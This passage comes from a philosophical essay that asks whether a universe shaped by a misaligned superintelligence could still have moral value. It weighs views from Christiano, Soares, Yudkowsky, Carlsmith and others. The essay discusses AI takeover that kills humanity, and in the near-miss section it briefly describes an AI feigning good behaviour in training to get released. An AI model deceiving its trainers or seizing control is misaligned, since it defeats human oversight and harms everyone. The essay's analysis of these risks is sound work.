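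Soares called this a fine summary and said he had meant the puppet shows as a direct answer to it, since they are strange rather than simple and still seem bleak. Christiano replied that the puppets' values still sound silly and simple, and that much of the horror comes from the AI killing everyone.

The restatement contains two arguments that support different conclusions. One is that an AI's works may be more interesting than paperclips. The other is that we should treat AIs as we would want them to treat us. If I were an AI whose makers found my interests dull, I would certainly want them to let me live, but it's harder to see why I could demand every galaxy within reach.

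### What would make a good successor?

In a 2018 essay, Christiano called an unaligned AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. He was extremely unsure how often an unaligned AI would qualify. He tentatively guessed that the value of what such AIs did in pursuit of their own goals might make up a quarter of what we would lose by failing to align them, though he could imagine the answer being zero or over 90%.

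He warns against confusing whether it matters morally how we treat an AI, for example because it can suffer, with whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. Compassionate people who argue for the AI's welfare may find that they have also argued for its plans. A conscious AI that wanted to cover the universe in cubes could deserve our protection even if it would be bad to let it carry out that plan.

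Optimists often picture AIs as our children, who will travel through space making their own strange equivalent of art. Christiano thinks comparing them to the corporations we create would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through space, pursuing its own strange equivalent of profit. He admits that neither comparison is at all accurate, but the corporation is useful because it undermines the assumption that anything we make will resemble us. He also expects companies to be able to build AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic, which might make people who doubted the automated PepsiCo look like moral monsters.

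Christiano still thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and offers a deliberately outlandish example. We could simulate a planet like Earth until evolution produced a civilisation, and then, shortly before it reached our level, show its people the real world and give them control of it. If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own world and gain one from another. Christiano thinks this exchange would be better for everyone than each civilisation running a 10% risk of extinction.

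Selfish civilisations could keep their own worlds and collect others, so the simulators would have to test whether their simulated people would be generous in the same position. Those people would have a reason to be generous, because they couldn't be sure they weren't being tested themselves. Christiano calls this "completely insane" and doesn't recommend it. But the mind it describes might still deserve to inherit a galaxy, even though nobody aligned it, because it came from something like the process that made us.

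A reader of the essay objected that we would trust the simulated people only because we expected them to be roughly friendly. Nobody deliberately gave them our values, but they would have to share some of them for the plan to appeal to us. The reader added that many people would be glad of a strange and wonderful AI civilisation but very few would want a boring one, and that this preference is itself a value the AI would need to share. This seems right, and it makes the phrase "unaligned but valuable" less paradoxical. An AI can be unaligned in Christiano's sense, because it isn't trying to do what we want, and still want some of the same things.

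Christiano also points out that a valuable result is unlikely to come about by accident. Suppose an AI's goal is to make a certain object that happens to be conscious and to enjoy its existence. The AI would probably still produce very little happiness, because it would be designing the object for some other purpose.

In 2024, Matthew Barnett answered Christiano in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He suspects that people think so little of unaligned AIs because they picture a paperclip maximiser, or another AI with alien or random preferences. He cites his own Twitter poll as evidence that this stereotype is influential. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he adds that anyone who wants to treat AIs very differently from humans should give a specific ethical reason, beyond that they run on silicon or came from deep learning.

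Soares would say that the AI won't want anybody to flourish. Barnett's argument therefore depends on what unaligned AIs would do with their resources. A critic who commented on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* asked Barnett what he thought humans and AIs would consume. It's a good question, because two civilisations can be equally rich and intelligent while one spends its wealth on happy lives and the other on computer chips that it collects for status.

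Even Christiano, who takes the idea of good successors more seriously than most alignment researchers do, would rather build an aligned AI. People with an aligned AI could study the question for a thousand years before deciding whether to hand over the universe, which they couldn't take back afterward.

### Strange beings are welcome

Soares and Yudkowsky, whose standard is cosmopolitan value, deny that they are parochial. On If Anyone Builds It, they say they care about minds that run on transistors and share none of our values, and they call a future locked into 21st-century morality dystopian.

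Soares uses an ice cream analogy to explain a misunderstanding that he thinks causes many of his arguments with other people. They hear him say that he wants the AI to like vanilla, as he does. What he wants most is for every sort of being to get its own favourite flavour. This is a rather specific thing to want, and he hears them say that the AI will automatically want it too. He can think fondly of a queen ant and hope that she gets what she wants, but this doesn't make her think fondly of him.

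Soares and Yudkowsky say that most possible minds aren't cosmopolitan. A superintelligence that isn't would use its head start to take everything within reach and prevent other ways of life from existing. They call this "a cosmic paradox of tolerance", after the old problem of whether a tolerant society can tolerate people who want to abolish it. Anybody who wants a diverse future can't give total power to a mind that would make it uniform. But Soares and Yudkowsky also say that a large and varied civilisation might one day choose to create a few minds that care nothing for variety or feeling, with suitable guardrails, because such minds could add something unique.

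They object to an intolerant alien's monopoly, but they don't think its intolerance makes its goal worthless. Aliens may already live in parts of the universe that our machines could reach, or may evolve there later. One reader of Christiano's essay concludes that if so, an expansionist AI with no moral value would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed all of us, because the war would leave the aliens alone.

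The claim about most possible minds is the weak point in this reply, since nobody will choose an AI at random from all of them. Some of Soares's readers suggest that humans became cosmopolitan because they evolved among others whose help they needed, so training AIs to cooperate with one another might have a similar effect. Others answer that an AI could understand cosmopolitan values perfectly without caring about them. Neither side has much evidence about superintelligences. However, a single intolerant mind would be enough for Soares and Yudkowsky's argument if it were the first to become powerful.

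### Neighbours who like paperclips

The debate tends to conflate respecting the goals of an alien that exists with wanting the universe to contain more of whatever that alien likes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the two in his essay *Being Nicer than Clippy* ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser).

Carlsmith imagines a human sect that appeared in the 1960s and has been growing ever since. Its members are kind, cooperative and law-abiding, and they mainly want to spend their own money on making paperclips, which they store in boxes in their garages. Carlsmith thinks a liberal society should not stop them, just as it should not stop people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. He calls the wish to improve what other people do with their own resources a "meddling" preference.

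Next, Carlsmith supposes that the sect gradually becomes the most powerful group on Earth by fair means. It never harms anybody, and everyone else keeps a very generous share of resources to use as they like, but most of the matter in the universe will become paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of catastrophe from the sect murdering its neighbours. People may use force to defend themselves against murderers, whereas a dispute over distant galaxies is more like two countries competing to settle empty land, since those galaxies don't belong to us in any meaningful sense.

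Carlsmith thinks that if humans found a peaceful civilisation devoted to paperclips, with no suffering and not much happiness, they should mostly leave it alone. He notes that Yudkowsky's stories about intervening in alien societies tend to involve aliens who do terrible harm, such as a species that eats its own conscious children. Preventing such harm is a much better reason to intervene than finding a civilisation's goals boring.

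Human kindness seems to work this way. A reader discussing Christiano's comment said he likes chickens, wishes them well, and would spend a large fraction of his resources on ending factory farming. But he wouldn't mind a future with no chickens, and he didn't think adding some would improve a perfect world. He believes he has obligations only to chickens that exist.

This distinction answers much of the charge of parochialism. We can refuse to build a paperclip maximiser without wronging it, because it doesn't exist and so has no goals for us to frustrate. Once somebody has built it, it does. Yudkowsky once proposed that a sufficiently reliable AI should do what present-day humans would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Carlsmith thinks that if we already shared the world with intelligent AIs whose interests mattered morally, it would be plausible to include their wishes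 too. The obvious reason to exclude them, that they want different things from us, would also justify excluding many humans.

None of this helps a misaligned superintelligence that has killed everybody, because it has broken the rules that would have protected it. Scott Alexander makes this point in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) by imagining a fleet of aliens who are more advanced than us and have hopes and dreams, but are coming to kill us and take the Earth. He bets that even Larry Page would fight them. He would be most willing to accept AI successors that didn't want to replace us by force.

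Tolerance isn't enough for a good future either, as Carlsmith admits. The inhabitants of a universe could respect each other's property and pass all their laws democratically while love, beauty and even consciousness disappeared from it. These will only last if somebody with enough power wants to keep them.

### Unreadable art, pebbles and leftovers

The worth of an alien's goal, beyond the respect we owe the alien, depends a lot on the goal. Alexander describes a hopeful future in which AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy and make art we couldn't understand, much as a caveman couldn't understand James Joyce's *Ulysses*. He thinks it would still be art, and beautiful in its own way. The AIs also have political squabbles and put up monuments to great robots of the past.

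Most people with cosmopolitan sympathies will agree that this future has a lot of value, and that our inability to follow the art doesn't reduce it. But we know from the description that these AIs admire things, argue with one another and remember their dead. We don't understand the art, but we do understand why somebody might spend a life on it. Alexander himself doesn't think we can take such things for granted. Music may be a side effect of how human brains happen to work, and other arts may come mostly from a wish to impress other individuals, which a single merged mind wouldn't have.

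Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters are harder to admire. In a parable from 2008, he describes a species that cares most about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The correct sizes are the prime numbers, but the sorters have never worked out the rule. They might think a heap of 91 was correct until somebody showed that it splits into seven equal heaps of 13. Some of them are confident that any sufficiently intelligent machine would build correct heaps. Yudkowsky argues that they are wrong, and that people who expect every intelligent machine to be good are making the same mistake.

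If the sorters are conscious, we have good reason not to kick over their heaps. It's less clear that we should want galaxies full of sorters, though we might if they had friendships and traditions and felt real joy when somebody discovered a new correct size. But if a mindless machine built the same heaps instead, very little of the appeal would remain, so the value seems to lie in the sorters' lives rather than in the prime numbers.

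Humans also find primes interesting, which may make us too generous to the sorters. Suppose the correct sizes came instead from a list of random numbers that evolution had written into the sorters' brains, so nobody could discover anything about correctness except from the list. Many of us would then think a life of sorting was sadder, even if the sorters enjoyed it just as much. A hedonist would call this a prejudice. Someone who thinks knowledge makes a life better could reply that the prime-sorters have discovered some mathematics, while the others have only memorised a list.

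The AIs that worry alignment researchers might be even stranger. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith describes the fear that training will leave an AI with "a complex tangle of strange, inhuman drives" that happened to earn high scores. Such an AI might want text with a certain rhythm, or scenes that resemble an approving user in only some respects.

A drive isn't worthless just because it is left over from the process that produced it, since human drives are leftovers too. People evolved a sweet tooth because sugar kept their ancestors alive, and they probably evolved tenderness towards babies because it helped the babies survive. We don't think less of parental love for this, so being a leftover of training isn't a good objection to the AI's goals either.

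An AI's drives aren't more worth fulfilling because they are intricate. We could add 200 exceptions to a sorter's rule, and nobody would think that obeying the longer rule was a better use of a galaxy. We admire parental love because it is concern for another being whose life can go well or badly. An AI with a concern like that could make a future worth having, however odd its other drives were. If all its drives concerned textures and rhythms, we could at best hope that it enjoyed them.

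### Whose standard applies?

All these judgements use human ideas about what is worthwhile, and those ideas can themselves be called parochial. A pebble-sorter would judge our cathedrals by how many stones they contain. Whether our standards are any more correct depends partly on an old dispute about the nature of morality.

Moral realists think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, just as 91 isn't prime even if someone believes it is. A realist would therefore judge goals by the true standard, which isn't anyone's own. Faggella sounds like a realist when he contrasts moral aspirations tied to 23 chromosomes with "the cosmic questions". Realism gives the charge of parochialism some force, because humans could be as wrong about cubes as a sorter who admires a heap of 91. But cubes might also be worthless by the true standard, in which case the AI is mistaken.

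A commenter on *Alignment and Succession* argues that anyone who says what determines value has to accept that replacing humans might turn out to be objectively best, and that it's too early to rule out every form of succession. This is fair, but it's also too early to endorse succession, and replacing humans by mistake would be permanent.

Some moral realists hope that a superintelligence would discover what is truly good, as it would discover new mathematics, and then do it. One of Soares's readers suggests that any AI able to reflect on its goals might settle on giving conscious beings good experiences. But it is doubtful that knowing what is good would lead an AI to do it, since a burglar can know that burglary is wrong and still steal. If Bostrom is right that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, an AI could know every moral truth and still make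 cubes.

Anti-realists think that moral standards ultimately come from the attitudes of those who hold them. Vox's article takes this view, asking "more valuable to whom?" and answering that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This is an incomplete reply to the successionists, because if a conscious AI is also someone, its cubes are valuable to it, and we still need a reason to take our own side.

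*Why I am not a successionist* argues from partiality against replacing humanity with AI. Its author prefers his family to strangers with similar qualities, and certainly wouldn't kill his relatives to replace them with people who were smarter, kinder and happier. He feels the same about humanity, although he would accept very gradual change if each generation endorsed the next. This argument doesn't depend on AI lives being worth less than ours, so a successionist can't refute it by describing how good the successors would be. But it mostly concerns people who already exist, and it leaves open what should happen in galaxies where nobody lives yet.

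Carlsmith thinks preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, whatever they are, fails in cases involving sadists, paperclip maximisers and people who don't exist yet. The view may appeal to anti-realists who want to be impartial, because it seems to favour nobody's taste. But people who don't exist yet are a particular problem for anyone planning a universe. If creating a satisfied preference counts as an achievement, the planner should create the minds that are easiest to satisfy. The best universe might then be another monotonous, tiled one, filled with endless copies of a mind that wants one titanium cube and has one.

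Soares agrees that the wish for every kind of being to flourish is a human value, "written in our hearts" rather than in the universe itself. One reader replied that the wish may then be the same kind of thing as preferring chocolate to vanilla, only a little more abstract. Another asked why he should give his broad, inclusive desires more weight than his selfish ones.

An anti-realist can accept that the universe doesn't rank these preferences, but they still have different consequences. Someone who likes chocolate doesn't need to know what anybody else likes, but someone who wants everyone to enjoy their ice cream has to find out. Cosmopolitan values come from humans but extend to other minds, so people who hold them have a reason to study the pebble-sorters' lives before deciding what those lives are worth, and they can change their minds about what they find.

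Yudkowsky goes further and says that the pebble-sorters don't disagree with us about what is good, because they are only asking which heaps are prime. They may answer that question very well. On this account, judging the future by human values isn't a bias, because those values are what we mean by "good". This argument is a little convenient, since the sorters could say the same about their own word for "correct". But Yudkowsky can accept that and reply that it gives us no reason to want more heaps.

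If the anti-realists are right, the charge of parochialism rests on a human ideal, fairness to unfamiliar minds. Neither a pebble-sorter nor a paperclip maximiser would be ashamed to learn that it had judged cathedrals unfairly. The people who make the charge do care about fairness, so they have as much reason as Soares to find out whether an AI shares that ideal before letting it control the galaxies.

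## How much better than a tiled universe would an intricate one be?

An AI could share some human ideals but not others. It might be fair to unfamiliar minds but indifferent to their happiness, or love beauty but not care whether anyone sees it. If value comes in separate parts, an AI that kept a third of them might produce about a third of the value, but if the parts depend on one another, losing one could make the others worth much less.

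To talk about a third of the value, we need a scale. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for Forethought, sets extinction at 0 and the best future that humanity could realistically achieve at 1. It values futures in between by comparing them to gambles between those two outcomes. For example, a future is worth 0.3 if it is as good as a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of extinction. Extinction here means that humanity dies out and leaves no morally valuable successor, so a universe of titanium cubes would also score about 0.

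### Can one missing value ruin everything?

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (Read the Sequences, 2009) that unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape the future, it will contain "almost nothing of worth". He thinks value has several dimensions, and that losing any one of the most important ones, such as boredom, would make the future worthless. He also imagines a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It would forever feel that it had just made a discovery or helped a friend, without ever doing either.

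Yudkowsky's last example is a mind that has all our values except that it doesn't care about experience. It would make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. He isn't sure such a mind is possible, but he thinks a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be". This case is close to the mindless intricate future, and he gives it no credit for its discoveries.

The essay doesn't defend the general claim. Yudkowsky says the defence takes up about three quarters of what he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias. His examples also don't cover small errors, because each removes one very important thing completely. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, credits this point to Katja Grace, an AI researcher. An AI that disliked repetition 10% less than we do might build much the same universe as we would. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky has made a stronger claim that covers small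 errors. He says that if we had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of what an AI built from it would fall rapidly.

Carlsmith thinks the nearest thing to a formal argument for this is "extremal Goodhart", a version of the rule that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Two standards can agree about ordinary options but differ greatly about extreme ones. For example, someone who judges fruit only by sweetness will usually pick ripe, nourishing fruit at a market, but if they could create any food, they would choose pure sugar. Similarly, an AI that used a slightly wrong standard to choose the best of all possible arrangements of matter might pick one that is no better, by our standard, than a random one.

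Carlsmith doesn't regard this argument as conclusive, since it needs an account of when and why the two standards diverge. The fruit-picker ends up with sugar because their standard leaves out nourishment altogether. Someone who cared about both nourishment and sweetness, but slightly too much about sweetness, might do nothing worse than serve rather sugary desserts.

The argument may also apply to human beings. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe of repetitive bliss, or with pleasant experiences that have no contact with reality. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would destroy nearly all value if they controlled the future. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's point that most moral systems favor giving to charity and forbid stealing from the poor, but recommend very different things when taken to extremes. Utilitarianism might recommend filling the universe with rats on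 heroin, and religious morality might have us sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Even two hedonists with slightly different definitions of pleasure might find each other's universe nearly worthless. Someone who strictly believed that value is fragile would have to worry that reading a book could change her values before she gained control of the galaxies.

Yudkowsky's side can reply that people would agree much more if they had time to reflect. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He doesn't accept the bleak conclusion either, because he thinks very many people would create something far better than paperclips if they controlled the universe. If he is right, value can survive moderate differences between minds, and we need a specific reason to think that an AI's differences would be worse. In the case of the puppet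 galaxies, the reason is that they contain no experience. An AI that cared about conscious beings but had slightly odd taste in music is a much less convincing example of value being fragile.

Having many AIs with different goals might not make the universe much better. Some people expect an ecosystem of AIs to share the universe and find this reassuring. Carlsmith says an ecosystem of staple-maximisers and thumbtack-maximisers that fought and traded with each other might be better than a monoculture, "but how much?"

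### Would training find a near miss?

An AI whose goals kept a good part of what we value would be a near miss. The online discussion *Why No *Interesting* Unaligned Singularity?* begins with an exchange in which someone asked Yudkowsky whether an AI that killed everyone might still produce things we would find amusing or cool. He said no. The person who opened the discussion was puzzled by his confidence, then offered an explanation for it.

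According to this explanation, training is a blind search that settles on the first goal that works well enough. Evolution selects for animals that spread their genes, but it couldn't have given reptiles that goal, because reptiles have no concept of a gene. It gave them a taste for certain physical sensations instead. If the search favours simple goals, it will find a crude one long before it finds anything as complicated as human values, or even an approximation of them.

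Suppose each extra bit in the description of a goal halves the chance that training will find it. Suppose also that a full description of human values takes 1,000 bits, and that a near miss must get 900 of them right while the rest can be anything. All the near misses together then have a relative probability of 2^−900. A crude goal that takes 50 bits to describe has a relative probability of 2^−50, so training is about 10^256 times as likely to find it as to find any near miss.

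Several participants dispute the premises. One says that real machine learning doesn't favour simplicity in this way, and that goals that appear early in training may steer what the system learns later. This could produce an AI with many non-human goals, which is a reason to expect a more varied universe, but not one with more of what we value. Another participant points out that many people want children for their own sake, which is fairly close to what evolution selected for, even though evolution had no foresight.

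A third compares AI to a Mars rover. A spacecraft that misses Mars usually misses by a little, because its engineers were aiming at Mars. People trying to build a friendly AI are also aiming at a target, so one small mistake might leave them close to it. The answer was that an AI with unrelated goals could behave perfectly during training because it understood that this would get it released, so the problem would stay hidden until then. The analogy's defender replied that this would be like crashing on the launchpad, and that training might give an AI roughly the right goals before it was clever enough to deceive anyone.

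The calculation with 1,000 bits also assumes that training must build human values from nothing. A system that learns to predict human writing must already represent much of what people care about, and a goal that refers to this representation might take very few extra bits. But a goal such as "whatever makes people press the approval button" might take just as few. So the simplicity argument is good evidence that a near miss won't happen by accident, but much weaker evidence about an AI that learned from human writing and whose makers were trying to give it human values.

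Some participants also noticed that it takes much less for a universe to be "interesting" than to be a "near miss". One admitted to an instinctive "wow, cool" at the thought of warp drives and Dyson spheres (shells of solar collectors built around stars), but didn't place much value on a universe that contained them. Space empires appeal to us partly because people invented them for stories, and another participant suspected that the most efficient machinery might be really boring, while agreeing that expanding spheres of AI control would be at least slightly cool.

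### From utopia to "meh"

In 2022, Soares sorted possible futures into seven groups and compared them with an empty universe and with the best that the reachable universe could contain.

| Outcome | Soares's definition |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | Achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Loses more than 5%, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations |
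| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than nothing, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than nothing, but not close to the worst possible |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

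Tiny squiggles are his example of Unconscious Meh, and the puppet shows would presumably go there too. The category is so broad that it could also include a universe with a wonderful civilisation around one star and cubes everywhere else, because that universe would contain very little experience for its size.

Soares expects a misaligned AI to leave a wasteland of squiggles by default. He thought there was a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of superintelligences would be conscious if we could produce hundreds of unrelated ones. He argues that a process can steer the world without thinking or feeling. His example is an imaginary time machine that performs random actions and resets the universe unless the outcome is full of paperclips. From outside, it would look like a brilliant planner that defended itself against every threat.

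He is more hopeful about aliens. He sees a 1 in 4 chance that his current ideas about consciousness contain a big mistake. If they don't, he puts the chance that many advanced alien species are conscious at between a quarter and a third. He thinks a random alien species would probably make the universe much better than an empty one, though far worse than humans would. Evolution shaped aliens as it shaped us, so they are more likely to care about something we recognise. For humans who never built superintelligence and were left undisturbed, his odds imply about an 82% chance of Weak Utopia or better. He says all these figures are off the cuff, but they show that he isn't demanding perfection.

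Soares thinks even unconscious aliens could have value. His best guess is that the most common kind of alien has no experiences but still turns galaxies into "something cool". He finds it plausible that, on reflection, people would strongly prefer a universe of such aliens to an empty one, because the aliens could have an amazing history and make fascinating conversation partners. This lends support to people who value intricacy without minds. It gives less reason to value the puppets, because he expects much of the value of aliens to come from our meeting them, and nobody would be left to meet the puppets.

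### Adding and multiplying

Suppose value has ten dimensions, such as happiness, knowledge, freedom, friendship and variety, and each gets a score from 0 to 1. An AI's universe scores 1 on three of them and 0.1 on the other seven. If we average the scores, it is worth

(3 × 1 + 7 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.37

If we multiply them, it is worth

1³ × 0.1⁷ = 0.0000001

or one ten-millionth of the best future. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, these numbers imply very different choices. Somebody who averages would prefer this universe to a 30% chance of the best one. Somebody who multiplies would give it up for a one-in-a-million chance of the best one.

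Averaging fits goods that are valuable even without each other. A concert is still worth hearing in a country with little freedom, and an unhappy scientist can still discover something. Frankena's long list of things worth having seems to consist of goods like these, since we can remove several without making the others pointless.

Multiplying the values of different goods makes sense when the value of each depends on the others. For example, having more people in a universe adds nothing if their lives contain nothing good. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a universe of free and happy clones would fall far short of the ideal, and so would one with a great variety of happy engineered drones. They also describe someone whose life is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression. That one problem may leave the person's wellbeing closer to that of an average life than to that of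 the best lives.

They use a simple model to show how quickly multiplication reduces value. Each dimension gets a random score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. The scores average 0.5 however many dimensions there are, but their product averages about 0.03 with five dimensions and less than 0.001 with ten. With five dimensions, three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034.

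The product depends heavily on how we divide up the dimensions. If we split one of the AI's poor dimensions into two, say friendship into loyalty and affection, and score both at 0.1, the product drops to a tenth of what it was, even though nothing in the universe has changed. The average drops only from 0.37 to about 0.35, but averaging is too generous. A mindless universe that scored 1 on beauty, variety and complexity and 0 on everything else would be worth 0.3. That would make it better than a 29% chance of the best possible future, but few of us would make that trade.

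A mixture of multiplying and averaging seems more believable than either alone. We could treat consciousness as something the other goods depend on, and so multiply by its score, but average the rest. If consciousness is one of the three dimensions on which the AI's universe scores 1, the universe is worth 0.3. If it is one of the seven that score 0.1, the universe is worth 0.04. If nobody is conscious, the universe is worth nothing, however intricate. This explains why Yudkowsky's example of discoveries with no one to enjoy them is so persuasive, without implying that every small mistake is a catastrophe.

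Even a universe that did well on all ten dimensions could waste most of its potential. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that we could affect. If value grows in proportion to the matter used, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that the best ways of using matter are far better than nearly all the others. In one survey they cite, over half of the respondents said their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

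A tiny fraction of the best possible value can still be a great deal in absolute terms. In the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, one contributor warns against picturing a future with a hundred-thousandth of that value as barren or hollow. Our own world might achieve less than that, even without any of its pain and harm. The warning is sound, but it concerns worlds with people in them. An ideal Milky Way would be valuable despite being small next to 20 billion galaxies, while a puppet galaxy may contain nothing good.

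An outcome that few arrangements of matter would produce can still be likely if someone is aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal make an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to make them. MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if we survive, was less than 1% of what it could be. He now says 5–10%, because people might come to agree about what is good, or bargain with those who disagree. Neither reason would apply to a universe made by a misaligned superintelligence that had killed everyone, because it would not be aiming at the good and would have nobody left to bargain with.

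### When we don't know which theory is right

Most of us aren't certain that complexity without minds is worthless. Suppose you have 10% credence in a richness theory on which the mindless intricate future has 5% of the best future's value, and 90% credence in theories on which it has none. Its expected value is then

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.005

or half a percent of the best future. That is better than nothing, which is what the cubes get. With 20 billion galaxies at stake, it might even be a large amount in absolute terms. It is still a loss of 99.5%.

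The calculation assumes that one unit of value means the same thing on every theory, and we can't learn from any theory whether it does. Setting the best future at 1 on each theory is simple but arbitrary. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this rule makes a theory's influence depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this rule, somebody weighing a choice with small, known effects would have had to give any theory on which value keeps growing with size less than a billionth of its old weight because of that discovery alone.

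We can see how much this matters by letting the richness theory's best future be worth k units when the other theories' best is worth 1. The mindless future's expected share of the best is then

0.005k / (0.9 + 0.1k)

This is about 0.006% with k = 0.01, 0.5% with k = 1, and about 4.6% with k = 100. It can't exceed 5%, because that is the value under the richness theory itself.

A theory that values the mindless future more highly could change the answer greatly. Suppose you have 1% credence in a theory on which the mindless future has 90% of the best future's value. If all theories have equal stakes, this adds 0.9% of the best future's value. If this theory's stakes are a hundred times higher, the mindless future is worth about 45% of the best, almost entirely because of a theory you are almost sure is false. Moorhouse and MacAskill favour methods of comparing theories that don't depend on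 the size of the universe, such as giving each theory the same typical spread of scores, but they don't claim to have solved the problem. Until someone does, the half a percent figure is an illustration of how small credences work rather than an estimate.

### Could intricacy make things worse?

All these numbers start at zero, so they leave out futures that are worse than nothing. Negative scores would be particularly misleading when multiplied, because a future that scored −1 for cruelty and −1 for monotony would get a product of 1, the same as a paradise. Suffering therefore has to be counted separately.

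A universe of identical cubes is very unlikely to contain any suffering once the AI has finished building it, but we can't be as sure about an elaborate one. For example, an AI that wanted lifelike puppets might find that the best way to make one weep convincingly was to give it something that works like grief.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has argued that a slightly misaligned AI could cause far more suffering than one whose only goal was to make paperclips. An AI with no interest in minds has no reason to fill the universe with them. An AI that valued living things but not their welfare might cover a million planets with hungry, frightened animals. One that valued drama would need characters who suffer. Soares similarly argues that aliens are more likely than an AI to produce the worst futures as well as the best ones, because they would share more of our concerns.

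Even a small risk of suffering could cancel the small value we found in the puppets. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they can suffer, and that if they do, their universe is half as bad as the best future is good. That subtracts half a percent of the best future's value, enough to cancel the whole gain from intricacy.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a stricter view, on which each additional good thing adds less value, so that a paradise around one star already achieves half of all possible value. If bad things work the same way and we count them separately, a hell around one star does as much damage as that paradise does good. With a hundred billion stars in each galaxy, one miserable star in 2 × 10^21 would be enough to keep an otherwise perfectly happy universe below half its potential value.

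Few people would trade away that much happiness to avoid that little pain, which may be a reason to doubt the view. Soares gives Strong Dystopia less than a 0.5% chance in every scenario he considers, and thinks weak dystopias are fairly rare compared with "meh" or good outcomes, at least for alien civilisations. But anyone arguing for an intricate universe has to show that intricacy is more likely to bring joy than misery, and we have little reason to expect either from an AI that is indifferent to both.

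### The four futures compared

The rankings below assume the alien minds are glad to be alive on balance. If they are miserable, the alien-minded future ranks below the tiled one on every standard except the first, unless something else about their lives makes up for it. A tie means both futures are worth nothing, except on the suffering-focused standard, where it means neither contains anything to regret.

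| Standard | Ranking, from best to worst | Is the mindless intricate future better than the tiled one? |
|---|---|---|
| Richness is the only good | The three intricate futures, in an order that depends on how we measure richness; then tiled | Yes, perhaps by a lot |
| Diversity is one weak good among many | Flourishing; alien-minded; mindless intricate; tiled | Yes, slightly |
| Hedonism | Flourishing or alien-minded, whichever is happier; then a tie | No |
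| Desire theories | Flourishing or alien-minded, whichever satisfies more desires; then a tie | No, even if unfeeling machines have desires that count, since a cube-maker's would count too |
| Objective-list theories | Flourishing; alien-minded; then a tie | No |
| Ten dimensions, averaged | Flourishing; alien-minded; mindless intricate; tiled | Yes, if some dimensions need no minds |
| Ten dimensions, multiplied | Flourishing; alien-minded, perhaps far behind; then a tie | No |
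| Only suffering matters | Tiled and mindless intricate tie for first; then flourishing; then probably alien-minded | No, and it is riskier if we can't be sure it is mindless |
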